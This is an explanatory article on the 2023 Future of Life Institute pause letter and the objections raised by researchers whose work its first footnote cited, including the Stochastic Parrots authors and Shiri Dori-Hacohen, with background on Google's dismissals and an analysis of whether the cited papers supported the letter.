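# Objections to the 2023 AI Pause Letter from Researchers Whose Work It Cited

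## The pause letter, its first footnote and the two research communities

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful new systems for at least six months. A footnote to its first sentence cited twelve works as evidence that such systems are dangerous. By the end of the month, five of the researchers behind those works had publicly objected. Four of them, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, wrote a joint reply (the counter-statement) accusing FLI of spreading fear and hype about imagined machines while neglecting harms that AI companies were already causing. The fifth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, argued that AI can worsen the gravest dangers, including nuclear war,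 without matching human intelligence. Much of the disagreement is between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, whose members study different harms and often trust different remedies.

### What the letter asked for

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), begins by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The drafters added "as shown by extensive research" and attached the first footnote to those words. The letter then lists worries ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might one day replace people altogether.

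The signatories called on every laboratory to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for technical safety research.

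The proposed pause was narrower than a halt to AI. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that research in general could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the drafters had not defined the "power" of a model or specified how to verify a pause.

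FLI's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, but the public first saw it about a week later. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) say it was published on Tuesday 28 March, while Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* gives Wednesday. A forum post resolves most of this discrepancy. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, linked to the text at 04:04 on 29 March. If the forum uses universal time, that was just after midnight in New York and still Tuesday evening in California.

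### The twelve works in footnote 1

The footnote first cites Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which is about the risks of ever larger language models. The other eleven works come from several fields, and sorting them takes some judgment.

- AI ethics accounts for two: the Stochastic Parrots paper itself and *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (2021), a catalogue of harms by Laura Weidinger and colleagues.
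- Seven belong to AI safety. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* are books about machines that might surpass human intelligence. The papers are Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Richard Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's *X-risk Analysis for AI Research*, and *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* by Michael Cohen and colleagues.
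- One is labor economics: *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how much of people's work language models could affect.
- Two sit between the fields. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* covers biased systems in use as well as the control of future ones. Benjamin Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and near-term AI as a potential existential risk factor* (2022) connects existing technology to the largest dangers.

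FLI drew most of its evidence from AI safety, including a book by its president, Tegmark. The Stochastic Parrots paper comes first because the list is alphabetical, running from Bender to Weidinger. That position still gave the paper a prominence its authors had not asked for, above work that came largely from a community whose priorities they disputed.

### Two communities and their vocabulary

A large language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and people use it to generate text. Bender and colleagues traced the growth of these models from 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a leading model of 2019 to about 1.6 trillion in one of 2021. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, in which very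 many people may live, is a key moral priority now.

Researchers in AI ethics study the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, labor abuse and loss of privacy. Many work in university departments of computer science, linguistics, law or social science, while others work in advocacy groups or the "responsible AI" teams of technology companies. Their best-known meeting is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared. They tend to recommend documenting training data carefully, auditing systems for bias, giving a say to the people a system affects, and making its builder legally responsible for the results.

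AI safety researchers study how to keep highly capable AI systems from causing catastrophe, including loss of human control. They work at nonprofits such as FLI and the Center for AI Safety (which Hendrycks directs), in some university groups, and at the companies that build the models. They usually propose technical research on making systems pursue the goals their designers intend ("alignment") and tests for dangerous abilities before release. Some also propose limits on how fast or how far companies may go, such as the pause.

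The labels describe tendencies, and many people fit neither neatly. The two communities' proposals also overlap. FLI wanted watermarks on synthetic media, an idea Bender and colleagues had raised two years earlier, and audits and liability have supporters in both communities. They more often disagree about which harm to address first, and whether talk of superhuman machines helps or hinders in addressing it.

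### The authors and their departure from Google

Only two of the four researchers who wrote the counter-statement had worked at Google, but *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* described all four as people Google had pushed out. Bender is a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and McMillan-Major, a linguist, wrote the paper with her there.

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. Gebru had trained at Stanford and was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but made almost no errors on white men. She also co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black AI researchers. Mitchell came from Microsoft Research and, according to TWIML's *Margaret Mitchell*, founded the Google team. By March 2023 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that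 hosts AI models.

The paper began as a Twitter conversation between Bender and Gebru. According to Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), it grew to seven authors, five of them at Google, who finished it for a conference deadline of 7 October 2020. It was a survey and position paper with no new experiments. Google approved it internally before submission, and the authors sent it to more than thirty people for comment. In late November, Google told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

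What happened next is disputed, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints the main documents from both sides. Gebru wrote to an internal mailing list that a senior manager had ordered the retraction at a meeting called with about two hours' notice. Nobody would tell her who had criticized the paper, and her manager could only read the criticism to her from a confidential document. She separately sent her superiors conditions for staying. She says Google then fired her. "I hadn't resigned – I had asked for simple conditions first", she wrote in a post quoted by Information Age. According to Fortune (2020), she said her managers had called the mailing-list message inconsistent with a manager's duties and ended her employment at once.

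Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. He wrote that the authors had given the company one day to review the paper, though Google's rules required two weeks, and that reviewers found the paper ignored recent work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru, he said, had demanded the reviewers' names and exact comments and had said that otherwise she would leave and "work on an end date", which Google accepted.

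The two accounts are closer than the words "fired" and "resigned" suggest. In both, Google rejected the paper after it was submitted, and Gebru set conditions for staying. They differ on whether a conditional offer to leave at a later date amounts to a resignation. Dean's own description fits Gebru's version rather well, since in it the end date was still to be arranged, and Google ended the job at once. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

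Mitchell's departure followed from Gebru's. She began to document how Google had treated Gebru and pressed people inside the company to apologize. In January 2021 Google locked her account, telling Fortune (2021) that the account had copied thousands of files and shared them outside the company. She had allegedly been searching emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to the London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots*. Google fired her on 19 February, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules in a statement to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell wrote that her team was being punished for the trauma of Gebru's firing, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). The paper led directly to Gebru's departure but only indirectly to Mitchell's, through the dispute over Gebru, though journalists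 often say that both women lost their jobs because of it.

The final version of the paper was due on 22 January 2021, when Mitchell was still a Google employee and Google still barred its staff from appearing as authors. She therefore appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether", and FLI copied "Shmitchell, S." into its footnote. According to an acknowledgment at the end of the paper, seven people wrote it and an employer made some of them remove their names. Bender later identified the missing three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* specifies "listed" because the four signed only for themselves, not for their three unlisted colleagues.

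### FLI and DAIR

FLI's founders include MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype developer. FLI's stated aim is to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from very large risks. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, and his foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving €3,531,696, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The significance of that money is less clear. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "major". Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

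FLI has since broadened its campaign and raised its demands. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter on both present harms and emerging threats. A statement dated September 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It has more than 134,000 signatures, compared with nearly 32,000 for the pause letter.

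Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, after leaving Google, to study AI and its harms outside the large technology companies. DAIR published the counter-statement. The listed authors had been making their case for some time before FLI cited them. On 17 March 2023, five days before the date on FLI's letter, they and their guests met for DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), which marked the paper's second anniversary. They discussed what had happened since the paper was published, including the exploitation of content moderators and an engineer's claim that a chatbot was sentient.

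### Ten days in March 2023

- **22 March:** FLI's page gives this Wednesday as the letter's date of publication.
- **28 March:** The letter becomes public, late in the day by American clocks.
- **29 March:** By 6:34 a.m. in New York, Kahn reports more than 1,100 signatories, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Updates the same day add objections from Bender and from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Some of the early signatures turn out to be fake, including those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, and FLI starts to verify new ones.
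- **31 March:** Reuters reports criticism from Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and Dori-Hacohen, along with Tegmark's reply, and counts more than 1,800 signatures. DAIR publishes the counter-statement, whose authors put the number above 2,000. FLI posts its answers to common questions on the same Friday.

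## What the cited papers said, and whether they supported the letter

Bender and colleagues wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", while companies were competing to build larger models. They wanted researchers to weigh the drawbacks before joining in. Most of the harms they described start with human choices about which text to train a model on and where to use it, and they wrote nothing about machines escaping human control.

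### Energy and money

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with energy use, arguing that environmental impact should be the first consideration for large language models. It cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. But the 284 tonnes include a "neural architecture search", in which a computer tries out many model designs to choose one, so the figure is a poor guide to the emissions from training a model once. A single training run of BERT, a widely used Google model, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States.

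Strubell's group had also estimated that using architecture search to gain only 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues worried that such costs would shut most researchers out of the field.

Climate change harms the poorest communities first, while the largest language models mostly serve people who speak English and can afford the devices that run them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether it was fair to ask people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in their language, Dhivehi. This objection doesn't require an exact emissions figure, but it does assume that language models produce a meaningful share of the world's emissions, which the paper did not try to show.

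### Training data too large to document

Builders of large models took most of their text from the web. Bender and colleagues argued that even such a huge sample does not represent everyone. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3 and GPT-4, from pages linked on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors had found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some groups off the big sites, and web crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where those groups gather.

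Filtering can then narrow the sample further. The makers of one large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. That removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages where gay and transgender people write about their own lives.

A model trained on the remaining text learns its prejudices. One study found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words. Another found that GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. The text also goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police killings of Black people and went back to cover older cases, but a model trained earlier would keep reproducing the older coverage. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called this "value-lock" and said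 that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to avoid it.

Testing a finished model for bias has limits. The automatic tools that score text for toxicity are themselves biased, and some give worse scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalized group. Testers also have to know in advance which groups to check. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" therefore recommends that builders document their data from the start and collect only as much as they can document properly. It uses the term "documentation debt" for the situation of a company whose dataset is already too big to document. Taken literally, the paper's rule would probably have ruled out GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 570 gigabytes of text, so in that respect it asked for more than FLI later did.

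### Fluent text that nobody meant

The phrase "stochastic parrots" in the paper's title comes from an argument about meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The authors reasoned that a language model never has access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. As support, they cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on them. On this account, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often they occur together.

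"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that people automatically interpret text by guessing at the writer's beliefs and intentions, even when the writer is a stranger. They do the same with a language model's output, imagining a person who means something by it. The paper describes this habit as dangerous because no person means the text or is accountable for whether it is true.

Several of the harms described in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had already happened or been demonstrated. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The researchers Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse got GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and extremists could use such text to easily fill a recruiting forum with apparent sympathizers. The paper also warned that biased text can teach readers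 new stereotypes and end up in the training data of the next model. When companies use a language model to sort people or documents, its biases can affect decisions without anyone noticing. Attackers can also extract personal information that a model has memorized, and larger models are more vulnerable.

The paper's list of harms does not depend on its argument about meaning. Someone who thinks language models at least partly understand what they write can still accept that a fluent mistranslation may get a man jailed. Critics of the paper have mostly attacked the claim about meaning, but only the claim about harm matters for FLI's citation.

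### The remedies

Bender and colleagues addressed their recommendations mainly to researchers. They said that before building anything, a team should weigh the energy and money it will use and hold a "pre-mortem", in which everyone imagines that the project has failed and works backward to the causes. The team should also find out who might use the system or be harmed by it, and learn what those people value. They wanted the field to move away from ever larger models and work on understanding how existing ones work.

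Larger models had helped to improve speech recognition, which produces captions for deaf people, and they did not want to lose such benefits. They suggested looking for other ways to improve captioning. They also asked whether, if large models did prove essential, builders could watermark the generated text so that others could detect it, and whether policy could regulate its use. The four later said in a public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that they had "proposed" watermarking. The paper raised the idea as a question near its end, so "proposed" slightly overstates it.

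The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted to step back from what it called a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", so the letter and the paper gave similar advice about model size, but for different reasons. The paper ends by warning that software designed to imitate people convincingly brings "risk of extreme harms". This is the passage closest to the sentence in the letter that cites the paper.

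### How present-day AI could raise existential risk

The other disputed citation is to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, two researchers who do think about human extinction. In it, they tried to connect the study of AI's present harms with the study of existential risk. Bucknall did the work as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization.

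Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrowed their main concept, the existential risk factor, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Such a factor might not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Ord's usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead governments to use nuclear weapons or invent worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI is already such a factor. They limited most of the paper to systems that exist or that developers have a clear path to building, so their case does not rest on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with at least human-level ability in every area.

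One of their causal pathways leads to nuclear war without requiring AI as intelligent as a person at any stage. It begins with governments that see AI as a contest. In 2021 an official American commission warned that the country's technological predominance was under threat, with China as the main rival. Such governments cooperate less and feel more pressure to fund autonomous weapons. AI may also make cyberattacks more accurate and efficient. The researchers leaned toward the view that it helps attackers more than defenders, though they called the question disputed. A state that can break into its rival's secrets makes the rival more nervous. If two nuclear powers reach this point and their competition turns military, a first strike becomes more likely. The smoke from a large nuclear war could then block enough sunlight to cause famine across the world.

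Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described a second pathway, from social media to pandemics. Platforms earn money from advertising, so their engineers train recommendation software to keep people looking at the screen. Posts that make people angry or confirm what they already believe do this well. Users become more polarized, and false claims spread more easily among them. Some then refuse vaccines or ignore quarantine rules, while the politicians they elect find it harder to compromise on a response. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen pointed to misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic and argued that the same behavior could be disastrous with a deadlier virus. They argued that social media could contribute to climate catastrophe in a similar way, since a public that cannot agree on the danger will struggle to act against it.

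They also described a government that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow. Such a regime could permanently damage humanity's future without killing many people, so a reader who takes "existential" to mean extinction would find this scenario much less relevant.

"Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor" drew on other research that had documented the surveillance, political polarization and tension between states in its pathways, but the final steps from those conditions to the ruin of civilization are conjecture. The paper openly presented a hypothesis. It gave no probabilities, mostly left out the ways AI might reduce existential risk, and called any ranking drawn from its diagram "speculative at best". It tentatively suggested that tension between states matters most, because it affects five of the six sources of risk considered. Some of the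 supporting detail is also weak. The paper said that training one language model emits 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which appears to be Strubell's figure of 284 tonnes, rounded up and without the caveat about architecture search.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accepted that some of the risks from AGI, the main concern of FLI's footnote, are real and deserve attention. In one of their pathways, states or companies racing one another may cut corners on safety, and the result could be catastrophic if they are still doing so when somebody builds an AGI. FLI's case for a pause relied on much the same reasoning about an "out-of-control race".

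### What the cited authors objected to

Gebru complained on Twitter about FLI's use of her paper: "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, she said one of the paper's main points was that people do great harm by claiming that language models have "human-competitive intelligence".

Bender agreed that companies should not rush to build ever larger language models, *Computing* reported, but objected that the dangers had never been about AI becoming too powerful. She later wrote in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026) that the 2021 paper was not about "AI", a term she refuses to use for language models or any other technology.

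Gebru's summary of her paper is fair but leaves out some of its arguments. She and her co-authors did warn that hype misleads the public and researchers, and they attributed several harms to people assuming that a mind produced the model's text. But their arguments about carbon emissions, biased data and leaked personal information would hold even if nobody had exaggerated what a language model can do.

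Whether FLI wrote "the opposite" depends on what "human-competitive intelligence" means. The letter's second paragraph describes the performance of AI systems, saying they were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The drafters supported that claim in a different footnote, which cited a study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues and OpenAI's technical report, not "Stochastic Parrots". A system could also compete with people at many tasks without understanding anything, and Bender and colleagues acknowledged that models were already beating tests designed to measure understanding. If the phrase refers only to performance, the letter and the paper are compatible. But the drafters chose the word "intelligence" and wrote of "digital minds" a few lines later, and "Stochastic Parrots" argues at length that people should not think of language models in those terms.

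Unlike Bender and Gebru, Dori-Hacohen shared FLI's concern with existential risk, but she thought FLI was wrong about how capable AI must be before the danger begins. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she told Reuters, referring to dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. She added that other important risks, which do not threaten humanity's existence, do not get the same "Hollywood-level attention".

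Dori-Hacohen also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a letter warning of machine-made propaganda. Civil society groups had reported that misinformation increased on Twitter after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge for the data that researchers use to study misinformation, and she said this had already affected her lab's work. Her charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the letter was right.

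### Tegmark's reply, applied to the two papers

In response to critics, Tegmark told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He said a citation did not mean that the person endorsed the letter, or that FLI agreed with everything they thought.

Tegmark was right that citing researchers doesn't imply that they support the letter, but he set a stricter standard than necessary for the sentence that cited them. Researchers often cite a paper as evidence for a conclusion that its author rejects, which is legitimate. Tegmark said that the cited researchers *endorsed* the sentence, which means they would have to accept, more or less as written, that research had shown "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The sentence makes or suggests several claims, and the two papers support some of them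 better than others.

| Claim | Bender and colleagues | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can pose serious risks to society | Yes, from biased text to wrongful arrest | Yes, including surveillance and political polarization |
| The risks extend to humanity as a whole | Not argued; the harms fall mainly on marginalized people | Yes, by making nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes more likely or worse |
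| The systems are dangerous because their intelligence rivals that of people | No; part of the danger is that people wrongly believe something like this | Not in most pathways; AGI matters in one |
| Research has shown it | Partly; a survey of documented harms and foreseeable ones | No; a hypothesis about how catastrophes might come about |

The citation of the Stochastic Parrots paper fails Tegmark's own test. Its authors plainly thought that language models posed serious risks, and "extreme harms" is close to "profound risks". But they would not have described the systems as having human-competitive intelligence, since they regarded that kind of description as part of the problem. FLI could have defended the citation as evidence that large models are dangerous, but not as an endorsement.

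The paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen supports the letter better. The letter's claim that systems with human-competitive intelligence can be dangerous does not imply that weaker ones are safe. If present-day AI can push two nuclear powers closer to war, a more capable version presumably could as well. Dori-Hacohen's comments to Reuters do not contradict the claim taken literally. She was objecting to what most readers would infer from it, that AI becomes a grave threat only when it approaches human ability.

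The letter's main demand encouraged that reading. A pause limited to systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left in use the recommendation software and facial recognition in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's pathways. The pause might have eased the race between states and companies, and the letter's other proposals, such as new regulators and legal liability, could have reached existing products. But their paper gave little reason to make GPT-4 the dividing line.

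This citation gives weaker support to the claim that research had "shown" the risk. Two researchers had proposed plausible ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe, and had said that the idea needed more work.

FLI could have avoided most of the objections by removing the words "with human-competitive intelligence" and writing only that "AI systems can pose profound risks". Gebru could not then have said that FLI had reversed her argument, and Dori-Hacohen would not have objected to that threshold. But the sentence would no longer have explained why the next generation of models in particular called for a pause.

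### Where the other cited authors stood

Reuters reported in its headline that AI experts had disowned the campaign that cited them. The objectors it named had written two of the twelve works in the footnote, and other cited authors supported the letter. Hendrycks stood by the letter in the same story, saying it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating if they happened.

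According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff consulted Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, while they were writing the letter. A contemporary copy of the signatures, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), lists him second and Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, sixteenth. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning and one of Michael Cohen's co-authors on the paper about artificial agents and reward, appears further down.

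Zachary Kenton of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is the twenty-fourth signatory. He co-wrote Laura Weidinger's catalogue of harms from language models, which has more than twenty authors and is the only other work in the footnote that clearly belongs to AI ethics. His signature shows that the researchers who wrote the ethics papers did not all reject the letter, but it doesn't show what Weidinger or the other co-authors thought. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, also signed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thanked him for his support.

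These names may not all be genuine, since FLI had to remove false signatures in the first days. *List of Signatories in the Letter* contains some obvious mistakes, including a retired American senator's credentials repeated beside someone else's name. FLI said that the names at the top of its list were genuine, but did not say how many names that included. The assurance surely covers Russell and Tegmark, and probably Kenton, but it may not cover Osborne, who is number 182. A cited author's absence from the early names is also weak evidence that they opposed the letter. Hendrycks is not among the first 800, yet he defended the letter in public.

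If the list is accurate, at least one author of each of five cited works therefore backed the letter, while authors of two works objected. This count somewhat overstates the independent support for the letter, because Tegmark was supporting his own organization's letter and Russell had advised on the text. Four of the five works also come from the AI safety community, whose members were the most likely to agree. FLI needed the other citations to show that people outside that community had reached the same conclusion, but most of the researchers who objected were outside it.

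## The case made by the Stochastic Parrots authors

Gebru and Bender complained on Twitter about FLI's footnote but did not repeat the complaint in the counter-statement. Its four authors made a broader argument about which dangers regulators should deal with and whom they should hold responsible. Bender had already posted her own line-by-line reply, and Mitchell's remarks to Reuters came out on the same day as the counter-statement.

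### The counter-statement from start to finish

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* begins with a two-sentence summary, which says that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. Regulators should therefore, it says, concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. The four could have published this summary even if FLI had never released the pause letter.

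The four then turned to the letter. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including FLI's call for systems that record where media came from and watermark synthetic material, but they thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business quoted them. They treated fearmongering and hype as a single fault because readers will fear "powerful digital minds" only if they believe that companies are building some.

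Gebru and colleagues blamed this focus on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do. They associated FLI with a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonize space and create trillions of digital people. They did not explain why this vision would lead anyone to neglect the present, but the usual argument is that if trillions of people may live in the future, and each counts as much as a person alive today, then even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any injustice now. FLI denied that it was unconcerned about present harms.

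The four listed three kinds of harm that they said the letter failed to address:

- Companies exploit workers and commit "massive data theft" to make products that profit only a handful of organizations.
- Synthetic media, meaning text, images and sound generated by software, reproduce "systems of oppression" and make it harder to know what is true. PC Gamer added the example of a fake picture of Pope Francis in a stylish coat.
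- A few people gain more power, which makes social inequality worse.

The four were fair to complain that FLI's letter did not discuss the people who label data or the artists whose work companies copy. They could also have said that FLI neglected the other two issues, but it was too strong to say that FLI left them out. Although the letter was mostly about future systems, its drafters briefly raised both issues when they asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the internet with propaganda and objected to unelected technology leaders making decisions for everyone.

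Gebru and colleagues were not surprised that a longtermist organization had written such a letter, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it and that journalists had covered it favorably. They thought fantasies of utopia or apocalypse were a dangerous distraction, because both exaggerate what automated systems can do. Such language, they argued, deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text, which leads them to trust the output too readily and to blame the wrong party. Axbom (2023), who recommended the statement to readers that day, quoted its sentence on this point: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." If a chatbot gives somebody dangerous medical advice, a headline about what "the AI" did draws attention away from the company that released it.

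The counter-statement's only footnote is about eugenics. FLI had listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. The four authors replied that eugenics is a real practice that has harmed people since the nineteenth century and still does. FLI's wording was careless, though it may only have meant that eugenics would have done even more damage if nobody had resisted it. The wording helped the four authors' argument because it described a documented injustice in the same terms as a possible one.

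Gebru and colleagues then set out the regulation they wanted. People should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media. Companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. The companies that build and deploy a product should be responsible for making it safe and for what it produces.

The four agreed with FLI that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want to leave them to academics who depend on Silicon Valley money either. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatized by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies take, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. FLI had instead left the safety rules to "AI labs and independent experts" (reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause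 Training of AI Systems*, 2023), largely the people the four did not trust to decide alone.

Finally, the four objected to the letter's use of the word "adapt". FLI had written of giving society time to adapt, and of coping with the disruption that AI "will cause". The four rejected the idea that society should adjust to whatever "a few privileged individuals" decide to build. They wrote that the race to build larger systems is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", but a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation can change. Gebru made the same point two months later in The Guardian's *'There was all sorts of toxic behaviour'* (2023), comparing the AI boom to a gold rush and saying that people decide whether any of it should happen.

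The counter-statement's best objection to the pause itself is that a six-month delay alone would not change what companies build or who benefits. FLI also asked for safety rules and new regulators, but its drafters still seemed to expect that companies would eventually build more powerful systems, and the four questioned whether anyone should.

The four were asking for laws, which can bind all the companies in a country at once. The race therefore need not be inevitable, even if a company that stopped on its own would lose to its rivals. That risk is a good reason not to rely on voluntary restraint. The four did not explain how such laws would work between countries.

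### Bender's reply of 29 March

Bender went through the letter on Twitter and in a blog post the day after it became public. According to Computing, she called it "just dripping with AI hype". But she agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, that people could use language models to spread propaganda, and that rushing toward ever larger models without considering the risks was a bad idea.

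Bender first disagreed about what the laboratories were racing to build. *Popular Science* quoted her as writing that nobody had developed a "digital mind" and that the laboratories "aren't in the process of doing that". *Computing* paraphrased the second part as a claim that nobody was even trying, which is stronger than what she wrote. FLI's letter quoted an OpenAI statement about artificial general intelligence. Bender's wording is consistent with a company trying to build a mind but being nowhere near doing so.

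Bender also objected to the description of language models as black boxes that nobody can understand or control. She argued that companies could control the models by choosing the training data carefully and adding safeguards before release, and that outsiders could understand them if companies disclosed the data and the architecture. Disclosure would help outsiders, who in March 2023 knew very little about what had gone into GPT-4. But it would not make the models fully understandable, because a company's own engineers already have this information and often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

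Bender ended by advising policymakers to ignore the "fantasies of the techbros" and listen to people who study how corporations and governments use technology to gain power. She also wanted those researchers to examine the word "AI", because she thought companies and governments used stories about AI to gain power too.

### Mitchell on whose priorities the letter served

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT4". Her main objection was that FLI, by taking "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", had put forward priorities and a story about AI that benefited its supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

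Mitchell did not say in the article how the supporters would benefit. One possibility is that if governments accept that the great danger is a future machine, they will turn to the people who already study that danger for advice and research. Another possibility is commercial gain. Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015 and was one of its external advisers. He had also co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, so some critics suspected him of trying to slow a competitor. Tegmark called that suspicion "quite hilarious" and said the campaign was not about one company. Mitchell's remark could be right even if the suspicion is wrong, because people can sincerely believe that their own field is the most important one and still gain when everyone else agrees.

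The same question about financial interests applies to Mitchell. Strict limits on powerful models could hurt the business of her employer, Hugging Face. The company's investors include Salesforce, according to a TIME interview with Mitchell. She told the magazine that she was not sure the misuse of open models, which anyone can download, did net harm. Neither her job nor Musk's funding of FLI makes their claims wrong, but both are reasons to check those claims more carefully.

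Mitchell's remark about privilege is harder to answer in this way, because her point was that people who can put off dealing with AI's current harms had decided what everyone should worry about first. If a biased system has denied someone a job or identified them as a criminal, they cannot wait until researchers have dealt with superhuman machines.

### How a warning can work as an advertisement

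Several of these objections rely on the idea that AI companies can benefit from warnings about their own products. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reported that Bender called the pause letter a "hot mess", partly because talk of doom makes AI companies seem more powerful than they are. According to TIME's profile of Mitchell, she also believes AI is less powerful than many people claim, and that talk of it ending the world helps the companies promoting it.

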